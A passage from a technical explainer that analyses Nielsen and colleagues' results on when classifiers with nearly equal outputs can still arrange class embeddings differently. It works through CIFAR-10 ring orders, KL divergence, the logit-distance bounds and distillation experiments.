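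Airplane and bird are neighbors on the ring in five of the networks (seeds 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7). In four others (seeds 1, 4, 8 and 9), frog lies between them. In seed 0, the order departs further from the rest. Networks from different groups can't have the same order, so most pairs of networks (at least 29 of 45) arrange the classes differently. The true number may well be higher, because networks in the same group can still differ elsewhere on the ring. But the order is far from random. Airplane and bird are at most two places apart in nine of the ten networks, while a random order would put them that close less than half the time.

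Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the pictures in some classes are so alike that placing those classes far apart would hurt performance, while other classes can go in several places equally well. They don't test this, but the losses in the table above make it plausible. A network that sometimes mistakes a cat for a dog has a much lower loss if the two classes are neighbors than if they are on opposite sides. For two classes that a network almost never confuses, the distance between them hardly affects the loss, and the random starting weights may decide the order.

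Some of the variation may also come from restricting the embedding to two dimensions, where the classes lie on a ring. CIFAR-10 has four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Even if all the vehicles lie together, a vehicle has to lie next to an animal at two places on the ring, and no choice of animal is obviously right. The changes that Nielsen and colleagues describe in detail all involve places like this: airplane is beside bird or frog, and truck is beside horse in one network and ship in another. An embedding with more dimensions doesn't have to put any particular vehicle next to any particular animal, so a wider network might not show that part of the variation.

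### One pair in numbers

Nielsen and colleagues also give figures for the two of the ten networks in which trucks have different neighbors. The m_CCA between these two networks is 0.55. Their test losses are 1.19 and 1.18, and the KL divergence between them is 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other. Their d_LLV, a distance between outputs that Nielsen and colleagues built from the variance of differences in log-probabilities, is about 1.55.

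A simple formula for evenly spaced rings helps interpret an m_CCA of 0.55. It assumes that all ten classes have the same number of images and treats each class as a single point. If θ is the angle by which a class turns between the first network and the second, m_CCA is the length of the average of the ten vectors (cos θ, sin θ), or the same quantity with one ring mirrored, if that is larger. When two neighboring classes trade places, for example, eight classes don't turn and the other two turn by 36 degrees in opposite directions, so m_CCA is (8 + 2 × 0.809)/10 = 0.96.

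| Difference between the two rings | m_CCA |
|---|---|
| Two neighboring classes trade places | 0.96 |
| One class moves to the far side of the ring | 0.76 |
| Two opposite classes trade places | 0.60 |
| The second ring has a random order | about 0.4 on average |

No single trade or move can produce a value as low as 0.55, which is closer to the value for a random order than to 1. Taken at face value, it means several classes moved, not just the trucks.

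Real clusters, however, are spread out and unevenly spaced. If the scatter of images within each class in one network is unrelated to the scatter in the other, it lowers m_CCA even when both rings have the same order. For instance, if unrelated scatter made up a fifth of the variance in each network, every value in the table would fall by a fifth, and moving a single class to the far side would give 0.61. Images that only one network puts in the wrong wedge also lower the score. So the 0.55 reflects both the change in order, which is visible in the plots, and an unknown amount of disagreement about individual images.

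### How close the outputs of the pair are

Nielsen and colleagues write that networks trained on CIFAR-10 can have dissimilar representations "despite assigning high probability to the same labels". In their discussion, they make the stronger claim of "close distributions in terms of KL divergence". Their figures for the pair don't support the stronger claim and aren't enough to confirm the weaker one.

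A KL divergence of 1.13 nats is large. It was only 0.07 for networks A and B in the cat example, which gave "cat" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The test loss is also a KL divergence, measured from the correct labels, so the two can be compared. If Nielsen and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over the same test images as the losses, the two networks are almost as far from each other (1.13) as each is from the correct labels (1.19 and 1.18). Even the artificial pairs they constructed to illustrate their theorem start closer together, at 0.89 nats, and their divergence falls to 0.0001 as the networks become more confident.

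The pair is weaker evidence because the two networks have clearly different outputs, so it is unsurprising that their representations differ too. Two trained networks with nearly equal outputs and different rings would be more surprising. Nielsen and colleagues prove a guarantee for d_LLV, but in two dimensions it is vacuous unless d_LLV is below 0.25, and this pair's d_LLV is 1.55. They also say that the outputs of their CIFAR-10 networks are not close enough for the guarantee to apply.

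The average losses could mislead in either direction about whether the two networks give high probability to the same labels. A loss of 1.19 means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct label is about 0.30. (A network that gave all ten labels equal probability would have a loss of 2.30.) A network could have a loss of 1.19 by giving the correct label a probability of 0.30, which is not high, on every image, or by giving it 0.95 on nine images out of ten and about 1 in 90,000 on the tenth. Errors that severe would be unusual for most classifiers, but they are expected on a ring, where a confident mistake between classes two places apart already has a loss of 13 nats. If one image in a hundred lands on the opposite side from its correct label, that adds 0.38 to the average.

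The large KL divergence doesn't rule out agreement on labels either. In the evenly spaced ring, for example, the first network might place a picture of a truck slightly toward the ships and output 86% truck and 14% ship. The second network has the ships two places away from the trucks and puts the picture in the middle of the truck cluster, so it gives truck 95% and ship about 2 in a million. Both networks label the picture "truck" with high confidence, yet the KL divergence from the first to the second is 1.4 nats, more than the trained pair's average of 1.13. Two networks could therefore average 1.13 nats while agreeing on nearly every label, if they often ranked different classes second. They could also do so by giving different labels to a large share of the images.

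Prediction agreement would distinguish these cases, but Nielsen and colleagues report neither the agreement nor the accuracy of the two networks. Accuracy alone would help, because two networks that each label 90% of the images correctly must agree on at least 80% of them. For their experiments on artificial data, they kept only networks with an accuracy above 90%, but they mention no such threshold for CIFAR-10. Their code is public, so anyone could retrain the networks and compute the missing numbers.

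### What the result has in common with the theory

Nielsen and colleagues most often write, more cautiously, that the CIFAR-10 result "mirrors" their theorem, in which two networks with permuted class clusters become arbitrarily close in KL divergence as their confidence grows. This is a fair description of the mechanism, since the class clusters of the trained networks also appear in different orders. Training produced those orders without anyone constructing them. The theorem alone could not have established that, because it proves only that such pairs exist, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that training need not find them.

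The truck example also suggests that the permuted rings might explain the large KL divergence. When a network isn't fully confident, it gives most of the remaining probability to the predicted class's neighbors on the ring. If those neighbors differ between two networks, their outputs differ and the KL divergence is large. The divergence would shrink if both networks became more confident while keeping their rings. If this explanation is right, the trained pair resembles an early stage of the construction in the theorem, before the two networks' outputs become similar. Nobody has checked this. Doing so would require separating the images on which both networks are confident from the rest.

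The theory and the experiment also concern different data. The part of the theory that applies most directly to trained classifiers is a corollary about datasets where each image has exactly one label, as in CIFAR-10. According to the corollary, two networks can both bring their loss on such a dataset arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues describe this as a statement about training data, but the losses they give for the pair are test losses, and 1.19 is far from zero. The training losses may be much lower, since a network can fit its training images closely and still have a high loss on new ones. In that case the corollary would describe the pair quite well, but if the training losses are also around 1.19, the networks are far from the situation it covers.

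### Test loss and similarity across all the networks

Nielsen and colleagues also plot the difference in test loss between two networks against the m_CCA of their embeddings, for networks with two, three and five embedding dimensions. Some pairs have a small difference in loss and a larger difference in representation, and others show the reverse. So a similar test loss doesn't guarantee similar embeddings in these networks. This claim is better supported than the claims about close outputs, but it is weaker, because two networks with the same average loss may be wrong about entirely different images, and then one would expect their embeddings to differ.

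Their discussion of the plot gives no average or range for m_CCA, and 0.55 is the only value they state for a trained CIFAR-10 pair, so it is hard to tell whether that pair is typical of the 45 or one of the most dissimilar. The counts of neighbors suggest that most pairs differ in order, but two networks that differ only in the position of the frog cluster could still score much higher than 0.55.

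The m_CCA values for three and five dimensions would be especially informative, because the ring no longer constrains those networks. From four dimensions upward, all ten classes can border on one another, so a class can gain a neighbor without losing another. If the different arrangements were mostly due to the restriction to two dimensions, m_CCA should be clearly higher in the five-dimensional networks. If it stayed low, the differences would need another explanation. Nielsen and colleagues describe the three sizes together and don't say whether the scores rise with the number of dimensions.

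## Why confident agreement leaves the arrangement of classes free

Networks with nearly equal outputs can still arrange the classes differently. The two trained networks with different neighbors for trucks don't show this, because their outputs also differed clearly. An example with four labels in a plane shows how it can happen, and the general theorem uses the same idea.

### Four labels, two of them swapped

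In the first network, the unembeddings of the labels A, B, C and D have length ρ and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every image has an embedding of length 1 at the same angle as its label's unembedding. The second network is the same except that B and C swap angles, so the embeddings and unembedding for B are at 180 degrees and those for C are at 90. Each image's embedding still lines up with its label's unembedding, so both networks label every image correctly.

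A label's logit is ρ times the cosine of the angle between the image and the label. For an image of class A, the logits are:

| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | ρ | ρ |
| B | 0 | −ρ |
| C | −ρ | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both columns contain the same four numbers, so the softmax has the same denominator in both networks, Z = e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ). The probability of A is e^ρ/Z in both, and the probability of D is 1/Z in both, so neither label contributes to the KL divergence. The first network gives B a probability of 1/Z and C a probability of e^(−ρ)/Z, and the second network does the reverse. The log-probabilities therefore differ by ρ for B and by −ρ for C, and the KL divergence is

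KL = (1/Z) · ρ + (e^(−ρ)/Z) · (−ρ) = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

Images of the other three classes give the same value, because for each of them the swap exchanges the logit of one neighboring label with that of the opposite label and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The formula therefore also gives the average over all images.

The m_CCA of the pair is 0.5, because the swap exchanges two points in the same way as in the earlier four-point example. This value is the mean of two correlations, each comparing a weighted sum of the coordinates between the two networks. The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for A and D and −1 for B and C in both networks, so the correlation is 1. The sum of the two coordinates is 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D in the first network, but 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D in the second, so the correlation is 0.

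None of the embeddings depends on ρ. We can make ρ as large as we like, which makes both networks more confident, and m_CCA doesn't move:

| ρ | Probability of the correct label | Probability of each neighboring label | KL divergence (nats) | m_CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.000006 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

The swap affects which later tasks a linear classifier can solve. Suppose A and B are vehicles and C and D are animals. In the first network, a straight line through the origin separates the vehicles from the animals. In the second, the two vehicles are on opposite sides of the origin with an animal between them on each side, so no straight line gets more than three of the four classes right. Roeder and colleagues chose linear equivalence as their standard because they wanted representations to be interchangeable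 in later tasks, where a new classifier would draw flat boundaries like these. At ρ = 12 the two networks aren't interchangeable for this task, even though their outputs are less than 0.0001 nats apart.

### The general theorem

Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever there are at least M + 1 labels. For any ε > 0, there are two models whose KL divergence is below ε and whose embeddings are far from linearly equivalent (Theorem 3.1).

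The proof for k labels in M dimensions, with M at least 2 and k at least M + 2, generalizes the swap and can be split into three claims. In the first network, each label y has its own unit vector v(y). Every image of class y has the embedding v(y), and the label's unembedding is ρ·v(y). The second network uses the same vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order.

First, both networks become certain of the correct label as ρ grows. The correct label's logit is ρ. Let c be the largest cosine between any two of the vectors. The vectors all point in different directions, so c is below 1. A wrong label's logit is at most cρ, so its probability is at most e^(−(1−c)ρ).

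Next, the two networks' log-probabilities can't drift apart too quickly. All logits lie between −ρ and ρ, so two logits for the same label differ by at most 2ρ, and the softmax denominators add at most log k to the difference. Multiplying the largest possible disagreement by the largest possible probability of a wrong label, and adding a small allowance for the correct label, gives

KL ≤ (k − 1) · e^(−(1−c)ρ) · (2ρ + 1 + log k)

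The exponential factor shrinks much faster than the last factor grows, so the bound goes to zero. For the four labels at ρ = 12, the bound is 0.0005 nats and the actual value is 0.00007 nats.

Some changes in the order of the classes cannot be undone by any linear map. In the four-label example, A and C have the same midpoint as B and D in the first network. In the second network, the midpoint of A and C is (½, ½) and that of B and D is (−½, −½). Multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves midpoints, as does adding a constant shift, so no linear map can turn one network's embeddings into the other's.

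The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Any M + 2 of the vectors that don't all lie in one flat subspace of lower dimension satisfy a relation w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … = 0 whose weights add up to zero but aren't all zero. (For the midpoints, the weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1.) At least two of the weights therefore differ. If the labels with those two weights trade places, the left side changes by the difference between the weights times the difference between the two vectors. This change isn't zero, so the relation fails. A matrix and a shift would have preserved the relation, so they can't produce the new arrangement. Since the embeddings don't depend on ρ, m_CCA stays fixed at a value below 1 while the KL divergence goes to zero.

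The pairs that Nielsen and colleagues constructed have the same two properties, an arbitrarily small KL divergence and a low m_CCA.

### How much confidence ten classes need

On a ring of ten classes, m_CCA can fall all the way to 0. Number the places on the ring from 0 to 9 and move the class at place n to the place given by the last digit of 3n. Classes that were neighbors are then three places apart. If the classes are equally large and equally spaced, every covariance between the coordinates of the two networks is exactly zero, and so is m_CCA. The KL divergence follows from the same kind of calculation as before:

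| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence (nats) | m_CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.9999995 | 0.00004 | 0 |

The theorem holds here too, but the KL divergence falls much more slowly than it does with four labels. Neighboring labels on the ten-class ring are only 36 degrees apart, so their logits are 81% as large as the correct label's, and ρ has to be several times larger before their probabilities become negligible. Even at 95% confidence, the KL divergence between the two rings is still more than one nat. The trained pair's divergence is about the same, at 1.13 nats, although real clusters are much messier than these. With ten classes in a plane, then, two networks need much higher confidence to have nearly equal outputs than to agree on every label.

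### Counting the arrangements

There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten classes to ten equally spaced places on a circle. The only linear maps that take the set of places onto itself are ten rotations and ten reflections, so dividing by 20 gives the earlier count of 181,440 ring orders.

We can count the orders that keep automobile beside truck and cat beside dog in a similar way. Treating each pair as a single block leaves eight blocks, which can be arranged around the circle in 7!/2 = 2,520 ways. Each pair can be ordered in two ways, so the total is 4 × 2,520 = 10,080.

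There are k!/(2k) ways to arrange k labels on a circle, which gives three arrangements for four labels but only one for three. Three points in a plane form a triangle, and a matrix and a shift can together move the corners of any triangle onto those of any other, in any order. Swapping two classes therefore has no effect on m_CCA, and the proof above doesn't work when k = M + 1.

The same is true of ten labels in nine or more dimensions, which includes networks of ordinary width. Ten points in that many dimensions are generally the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. If the ten class centers form a simplex in each of two full-width networks, an invertible matrix and a shift can always line up all ten centers exactly. A change of coordinates can therefore remove any difference in which classes the truck center lies between. In three to eight dimensions,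 ten classes can still have arrangements that are not linearly related, although they no longer have to form a ring.

### When there is only one label more than there are dimensions

Nielsen and colleagues need a separate construction for the case k = M + 1. Since a linear map can always align the class centers, the construction has to change something inside the classes.

One way to do this is to vary the lengths of the embeddings. For example, suppose the embeddings have one dimension and there are two labels, cat and dog. The unembedding of "cat" is ρ/2 and that of "dog" is −ρ/2, so the log-odds of cat against dog are ρ times the embedding. In the first network, half of the cat images have the embedding 1 and the other half have 10, while half of the dog images have −1 and the other half have −10. In the second network, the two halves of each class swap embeddings, which leaves the center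 of each class and the label of every image unchanged.

With one dimension, m_CCA is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of embeddings. For four equally large groups of images, the products of the two embeddings add up to 40 and the squares of each add up to 202, so the correlation is 40/202, or 0.20. If the far images are t times as far out as the near ones, the correlation is 2t/(1 + t²), which is 0.02 for t = 100. The same formula gives all M canonical correlations when M + 1 classes point toward the corners of a regular simplex in M dimensions, so a large enough t makes m_CCA as small as one likes.

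The outputs again become almost equal. At ρ = 6, the probability of the correct label is 0.9975 for a near image and differs from 1 only in the 26th or 27th decimal place for a far image. The average KL divergence is 0.067 nats at ρ = 6 and 0.0003 nats at ρ = 12. The networks differ greatly in which images they classify most confidently, but all the correct-label probabilities are so close to 1 that they barely differ between networks.

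This construction also works with more labels and in wider networks. It doesn't move the class centers, so the relation between cats, dogs and trucks stays the same. Whether the difference matters depends on how the embeddings are used. Someone who uses the length of an embedding to pick out unusual images would get different answers from the two networks, but someone who only wants to know which classes lie near each other would get the same answer from both.

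### Where the information about the arrangement is

KL divergence averages the differences in log-probability across labels, weighting each label by its probability. In the four-label example at ρ = 12, the two networks' probabilities for B differ by a factor of about 160,000 on an image of class A. But the first network gives B a probability of only 0.000006, so this difference contributes 0.00007 nats. Raising ρ by 1 increases the difference in log-probability by 1 and divides its weight by about 2.7. The distance between the two networks' logits therefore grows in proportion to ρ while the KL divergence goes to zero. The KL divergence in the opposite direction also goes to zero, because the second network's weights for the wrong labels are just as small.

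The probabilities of unlikely labels are also needed to locate an image. In the proof of the identifiability theorem, M log-odds determine an image's position relative to the unembeddings. Each of these log-odds compares two labels, at least one of which has a tiny probability if the image is confidently labeled. If "truck" has a probability of 0.99999, the image is deep inside the truck wedge, but finding out whether the next wedge belongs to ships or horses would require comparing the probabilities of "ship" and "horse", and both might be below one in a million.

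Nielsen and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation. They write that without further assumptions about the models, some labels can have extremely small probabilities, and that changing those probabilities can alter the geometry of the representation greatly and nonlinearly while barely increasing the KL divergence.

This is consistent with the identifiability theorem. At every finite ρ the two networks' outputs differ, though perhaps only in the fifth or tenth decimal place, and anyone with all the exact probabilities could recover the arrangement by taking logarithms. An average weighted by probability loses this information, but a distance that weights log-probabilities differently can still detect it.

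### Loss and likelihood

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it contains even less information about the arrangement of classes than KL divergence, which includes every label. In the four-label example, the two networks have exactly the same loss on every image at every value of ρ, even at ρ = 3, where the KL divergence between them is still 0.129 nats.

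This point predates the theorem. In *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, a paper for the UniReps workshop at NeurIPS, Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) examined whether the identifiability theorem can explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. They raised two difficulties. First, networks with different random starting weights almost never assign exactly equal likelihoods, so the paper describes how far two representations can deviate from a linear relation, given the difference in log-likelihoods. Second, two models can both have a nearly optimal loss and still have very different representations, which the paper attributes to an "underappreciated difference between loss and likelihood".

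The loss averages negative log-likelihoods only over the labels that occur in the data, but the identifiability theorem also requires agreement on the labels that never occur with a given image.

Nielsen and colleagues turn this observation into Corollary 3.2 of their 2025 paper, which covers near-zero losses on datasets with exactly one label per image. The construction above shows why two models can both reach such losses without being close to linearly equivalent. If the probability of each wrong label is at most e^(−(1−c)ρ), the loss on every image is at most (k − 1)·e^(−(1−c)ρ), whatever the order of the classes.

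Two networks with very low losses can still have a large KL divergence between them, so the corollary doesn't follow directly from the theorem. Suppose that on a photograph of a cat, one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, the other gives it e^(−100), and both give the rest to "cat". Both losses are at most 0.01 nats, but the KL divergence from the first network to the second is 0.94 nats. This can't happen in the theorem's construction, because both networks have the same ρ, which limits how much their log-probabilities can differ. Two independently trained networks aren't linked in this way. A pair with low losses and a large KL divergence would still be an example of the corollary, though not of the theorem.

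### What training would have to do

The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds pairs of classifiers with nearly equal outputs but different arrangements of classes. However many arrangements are possible, training might produce the same ring order almost every time.

Suppose the ten classes were interchangeable, meaning that swapping the pictures of any two classes would leave the dataset statistically the same. Neither the random starting weights nor gradient descent favors any label. If training on such data always produced an evenly spaced ring, each of the 181,440 orders would therefore be equally likely, and two independent runs would almost never agree on the order. So training in a plane should produce different arrangements from run to run unless something in the data makes some orders better than others.

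The classes of CIFAR-10 are not interchangeable, as the constant pairing of cats with dogs shows. Whether training settles on one order depends on how much the loss varies between orders, and that depends on the images that a network can't label with confidence. In the construction, all images of a class share a single embedding, and the order has no effect on the loss. Real photographs that look like two classes at once make the loss lower for some orders than for others, because mistakes between neighbors on the ring raise the loss less. This difference shrinks as the network learns to label its training images with certainty, but the order may already be set by then.

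Ordinary training also stops well short of the limit in the theorem. The KL divergence goes to zero only if ρ grows without bound, and common practices such as stopping after a fixed number of steps and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, work against this growth. Nielsen and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that a bound on the lengths of the embeddings and unembeddings is equivalent to a minimum probability for every label, and that such a minimum rules out pairs that are arbitrarily close in KL divergence yet far from linearly equivalent. Every network that finishes training has such a minimum on its training images, but it may be so small that it hardly restricts the arrangement. In the four-label example at ρ = 12, the least likely label has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion, and the two networks are exactly as far from linearly equivalent as they were at ρ = 3.

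## Which closeness of outputs limits the difference, and what distilled networks show

KL divergence gives unlikely labels almost no weight, so a distance that gives them more weight might better limit how much representations differ. Nielsen and colleagues proposed two such distances, one in the 2025 paper and one in the 2026 paper. For each, they prove that two networks have similar representations if their outputs are close enough by that distance.

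### A distance built from variances of log-probabilities

The 2025 distance from Nielsen and colleagues, d_LLV, measures how much the leftover term in the identifiability proof varies across images. If that term were the same for every image, it would be a harmless shift.

They first put the log-odds of the two networks on a common scale. For each label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation over images of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), the log-odds of y against the pivot, and let s′(y) be the same quantity in the second network. Then

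t₁ = the largest value, over labels y, of SDₓ[ log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y) ]

where SDₓ is the standard deviation over images. The maximum also covers the same expression with the pivot's log-probabilities in the two numerators. A second term, t₂, exchanges the roles of images and labels: it takes standard deviations over labels and compares each image with a pivot image. The distance is

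d_LLV = max( t₁, t₂, λt₃, λt₄ )

Here t₃ is the largest difference between s(y) and s′(y), t₄ is its counterpart for images, and λ is a small constant (0.00001 in the experiments). Without t₃ and t₄, the distance between two networks with different outputs could be zero. For example, in an evenly spaced ring, doubling every logit changes the probabilities but leaves t₁ and t₂ at zero.

**Theorem.** If d_LLV between two networks is at most ε, then d_SVD between their log-odds is at most 2Mε.

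A matching limit holds for the unembeddings. The theorem requires slightly more than the diversity condition. The distance d_LLV uses the pivot label and all the other labels except one. After subtracting the pivot's unembedding from those of the other labels used, any M of the resulting vectors must be linearly independent in both networks.

Since d_SVD never exceeds 1, the limit is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, 0.1 for five and 0.056 for nine. The CIFAR-10 pair has an ε of about 1.55, which is far too high.

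The following argument shows why a small d_LLV has this effect and gives a stricter limit. After division by s(y) and s′(y), the log-odds of y have a standard deviation of 1 in both networks. The difference between the two scaled log-odds is a difference of two quantities that t₁ covers, so its standard deviation is at most 2ε. If r is the correlation between the scaled log-odds, the variance of their difference is 2 − 2r. Therefore 2 − 2r ≤ 4ε², so r ≥ 1 − 2ε².

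These correlations are the diagonal entries of the matrix behind d_SVD, which is 1 minus the average singular value. The singular values of a matrix add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries, so d_SVD is at most 2ε², however many dimensions there are. At ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.02, compared with 0.4 from the theorem in two dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 2Mε is not tight and conjecture that a better one exists. But even 2ε² becomes uninformative at ε = 0.71, which is less than half the value for the CIFAR-10 pair.

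A large d_LLV doesn't prove that two representations differ, because d_LLV is a maximum and disagreement on one label is enough to raise it. But it does detect pairs that KL divergence misses. As KL divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats across the artificial pairs, d_LLV stays at 1.32. This is because longer unembeddings multiply the log-odds and their standard deviations by the same factor, which cancels.

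### The logit distance

The 2026 distance is simpler. Write u(x) for the list of centered logits that a network computes for image x. The logit distance is the root mean square difference between two such lists:

d_logit² = average over images of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

The logit distance counts every label equally, however improbable the label is. In the four-label example with two swapped classes, the two models' logits differ by ρ for two of the labels on every image and agree for the others, so the logit distance is √2·ρ. At ρ = 12, the logit distance is about 17, while the KL divergence is 0.00007 nats.

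Statisticians who work with proportions, such as the mineral composition of rocks, use this quantity for single compositions and call it the Aitchison distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the averaged version is a proper distance for this family of models, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only if the outputs are equal. They also prove that the KL divergence is never more than half the squared logit distance, so the CIFAR-10 pair, with a KL divergence of 1.13 nats between its networks, has a logit distance of at least 1.5.

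### Why close logits force similar embeddings

The first guarantee concerns m_CCA. Let μ be the variance of the first network's logits along the direction in which they vary least, counting only the M directions in which they vary at all. Then

m_CCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (Mμ)

This is because each network's logits are a linear function of its embeddings. The best linear map from the second network's embeddings to the first's leaves a residual. The second network's logits can't reproduce the part of the first network's logits that comes from this residual, so that part adds in full to the logit distance.

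The canonical correlations measure the size of the residual. If r is one of them, a share 1 − r² of the variance in that direction is unexplained. Each unexplained share adds at least μ(1 − r²) to the squared logit distance, so the M values of 1 − r² add up to at most d_logit²/μ. Dividing by M and using r ≥ r² gives the bound. Exchanging embeddings and unembeddings in this argument gives the same bound for the unembeddings.

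The bound therefore depends on the logit distance relative to the spread of the logits. In the four-label example, μ is ρ² and the squared logit distance is 2ρ², so the bound is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0 at every ρ. This is correct but useless, since the actual m_CCA is 0.5. To guarantee an m_CCA of 0.9 in two dimensions, the bound requires a squared logit distance of at most μ/5.

The bound in this form doesn't apply to a full-width CIFAR-10 network, because μ is zero when M is 512 and the logits vary in at most nine directions. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the comparison can be restricted to the space the unembeddings span. Close logits then force the representations to be similar within that space, but not in the remaining dimensions.

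### A dissimilarity that includes the unembeddings

Two networks can have a small KL divergence and an m_CCA close to 1 for their embeddings without being linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues construct a pair with eight labels in which the embeddings are identical and the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. Some images are ambiguous between labels 5 and 6, and their embeddings lie exactly midway between the two unembeddings, so swapping those unembeddings leaves both labels equally probable for these images. The unembeddings of labels 7 and 8 are swapped in the same way. With both swaps, m_CCA for the unembeddings is only 0.67.

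Even perfect scores for both embeddings and unembeddings do not guarantee that two networks agree on labels. Rotating a network's embeddings by 45 degrees in one direction and its unembeddings by 45 degrees in the other keeps both scores at 1, but the new network labels many images differently.

The 2026 paper therefore introduces a measure that uses embeddings and unembeddings together. Each choice of a pivot and M other labels gives the matrices L, L′ and A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ, as in the proof of the identifiability theorem. When the outputs are not equal, A depends on this choice and the mapping leaves an error. The dissimilarity d_rep is the root mean square of the error f(x) − A f′(x) over all images, pivots and sets of M other labels. With ten labels and two dimensions, there are 360 choices of pivot and other labels. With 100 labels and 50 dimensions, there are about 5·10²⁸ for each pivot, so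 Nielsen and colleagues sample 200 of them.

If every choice of labels gives an invertible L, d_rep is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero. Otherwise, for k labels,

d_rep ≤ √(2M/(k − 1)) · d_logit / σ

where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L, that is, the smallest factor by which any of them can scale a vector. The error is the leftover term L⁻ᵀδ(x) from the identifiability proof, so it is at most 1/σ times as long as δ(x), the difference in log-odds. Averaging over pivots and label sets turns the differences in log-odds into the logit distance and produces the constant, which is 0.67 for ten labels in two dimensions.

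Unlike m_CCA, d_rep has no fixed maximum. It also depends on scale. Multiplying the first network's embeddings by ten and dividing its unembeddings by ten leaves every output unchanged but makes d_rep ten times as large. It is a good test for exact equivalence, but a value of 5, for example, means little unless we know the size of the embeddings.

### When a small KL divergence is enough

KL divergence can limit the logit distance if no label ever becomes too improbable. Suppose that both networks give every label a probability of at least τ on every image, with τ below 1/3. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

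d_logit² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · KL

The floor limits how much a disagreement about an unlikely label can shrink in the KL divergence, but the factor in the bound is very large. For τ = 0.001, log τ is −6.9 and the factor is about 191,000. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats, which is small by most standards, therefore allows a squared logit distance as large as 1,900.

That limit is weaker than the one set by the probability floor alone. With ten labels and a floor of 0.001, the two networks' log-probabilities for any label can differ by at most 6.9, so the squared logit distance can't exceed 10 × 6.9², or about 477, whatever the KL divergence is. The KL divergence has to fall below 0.0025 nats before it gives a tighter limit.

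A guarantee about embeddings requires still smaller values. In an evenly spaced ring of ten classes whose least likely label has a probability of 0.001, μ is 22.5, so the bound on m_CCA is positive only if the squared logit distance is below 45. This requires a KL divergence below 0.00024 nats. Such a ring gives the correct label a probability of only 0.41. In a ring that gives it 0.95, the least likely label has a probability of about 3·10⁻¹⁷ and the factor is about 2·10²⁰.

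A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much. With two labels, if one network gives the rarer label a probability of 0.002 and the other gives it 0.001, the log-probabilities of that label differ by 0.69, while the KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats. Halving both probabilities leaves the difference at 0.69 but roughly halves the KL divergence. The factor 1/τ is therefore unavoidable, apart from the logarithm. Nielsen and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't remove it. They conclude that the bound fails to provide "nontrivial control in practice".

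### Networks that copy a teacher

Knowledge distillation can be used to study what training does when it brings two networks' outputs close together, which the counterexamples and bounds don't show. One trains a network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another network (the teacher) instead of the labels in the dataset. The usual loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, but one can also minimize a difference between their logits.

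Nielsen and colleagues trained students with three losses: KL divergence, the squared logit distance, and the sum of absolute differences between logits, which tends to make training more stable. For each of three datasets, they used five teachers and trained five students per teacher with each loss. They then compared every student with its teacher on test data.

The dataset closest to CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. The teacher was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and the students were ResNet-18s. All had 50-dimensional embeddings, so with 100 labels they could satisfy the diversity condition. The synthetic dataset has seven classes of points in a plane, with each class spread over four spiral arms. Its teachers and students were small networks with two-dimensional embeddings.

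| Dataset and loss | Accuracy | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance | m_CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, KL divergence | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100, absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, squared logit distance | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| Synthetic, KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic, absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
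| Synthetic, squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |

The teachers had an accuracy of 0.540 on CIFAR-100 and 0.999 on the synthetic dataset. On both datasets, the students that matched logits had embeddings much closer to a linear function of the teacher's, and their accuracy was equal or slightly better.

In the most striking case, the KL students on the synthetic data and their teachers each label 99.9% of the points correctly, so they must agree on at least 99.8% of them. Their KL divergence of 0.046 nats is smaller than the 0.07 between networks A and B in the cat example. But their logit distance is 77 over seven labels, so a typical logit is off by about 29, and m_CCA is only 0.58. In plots of one teacher and two of its students, class 1 lies next to classes 2 and 6 in the teacher and in the student that matched logits, but not in the KL student. Training can therefore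 produce two networks that agree on nearly every label and have a small KL divergence, but arrange the classes differently.

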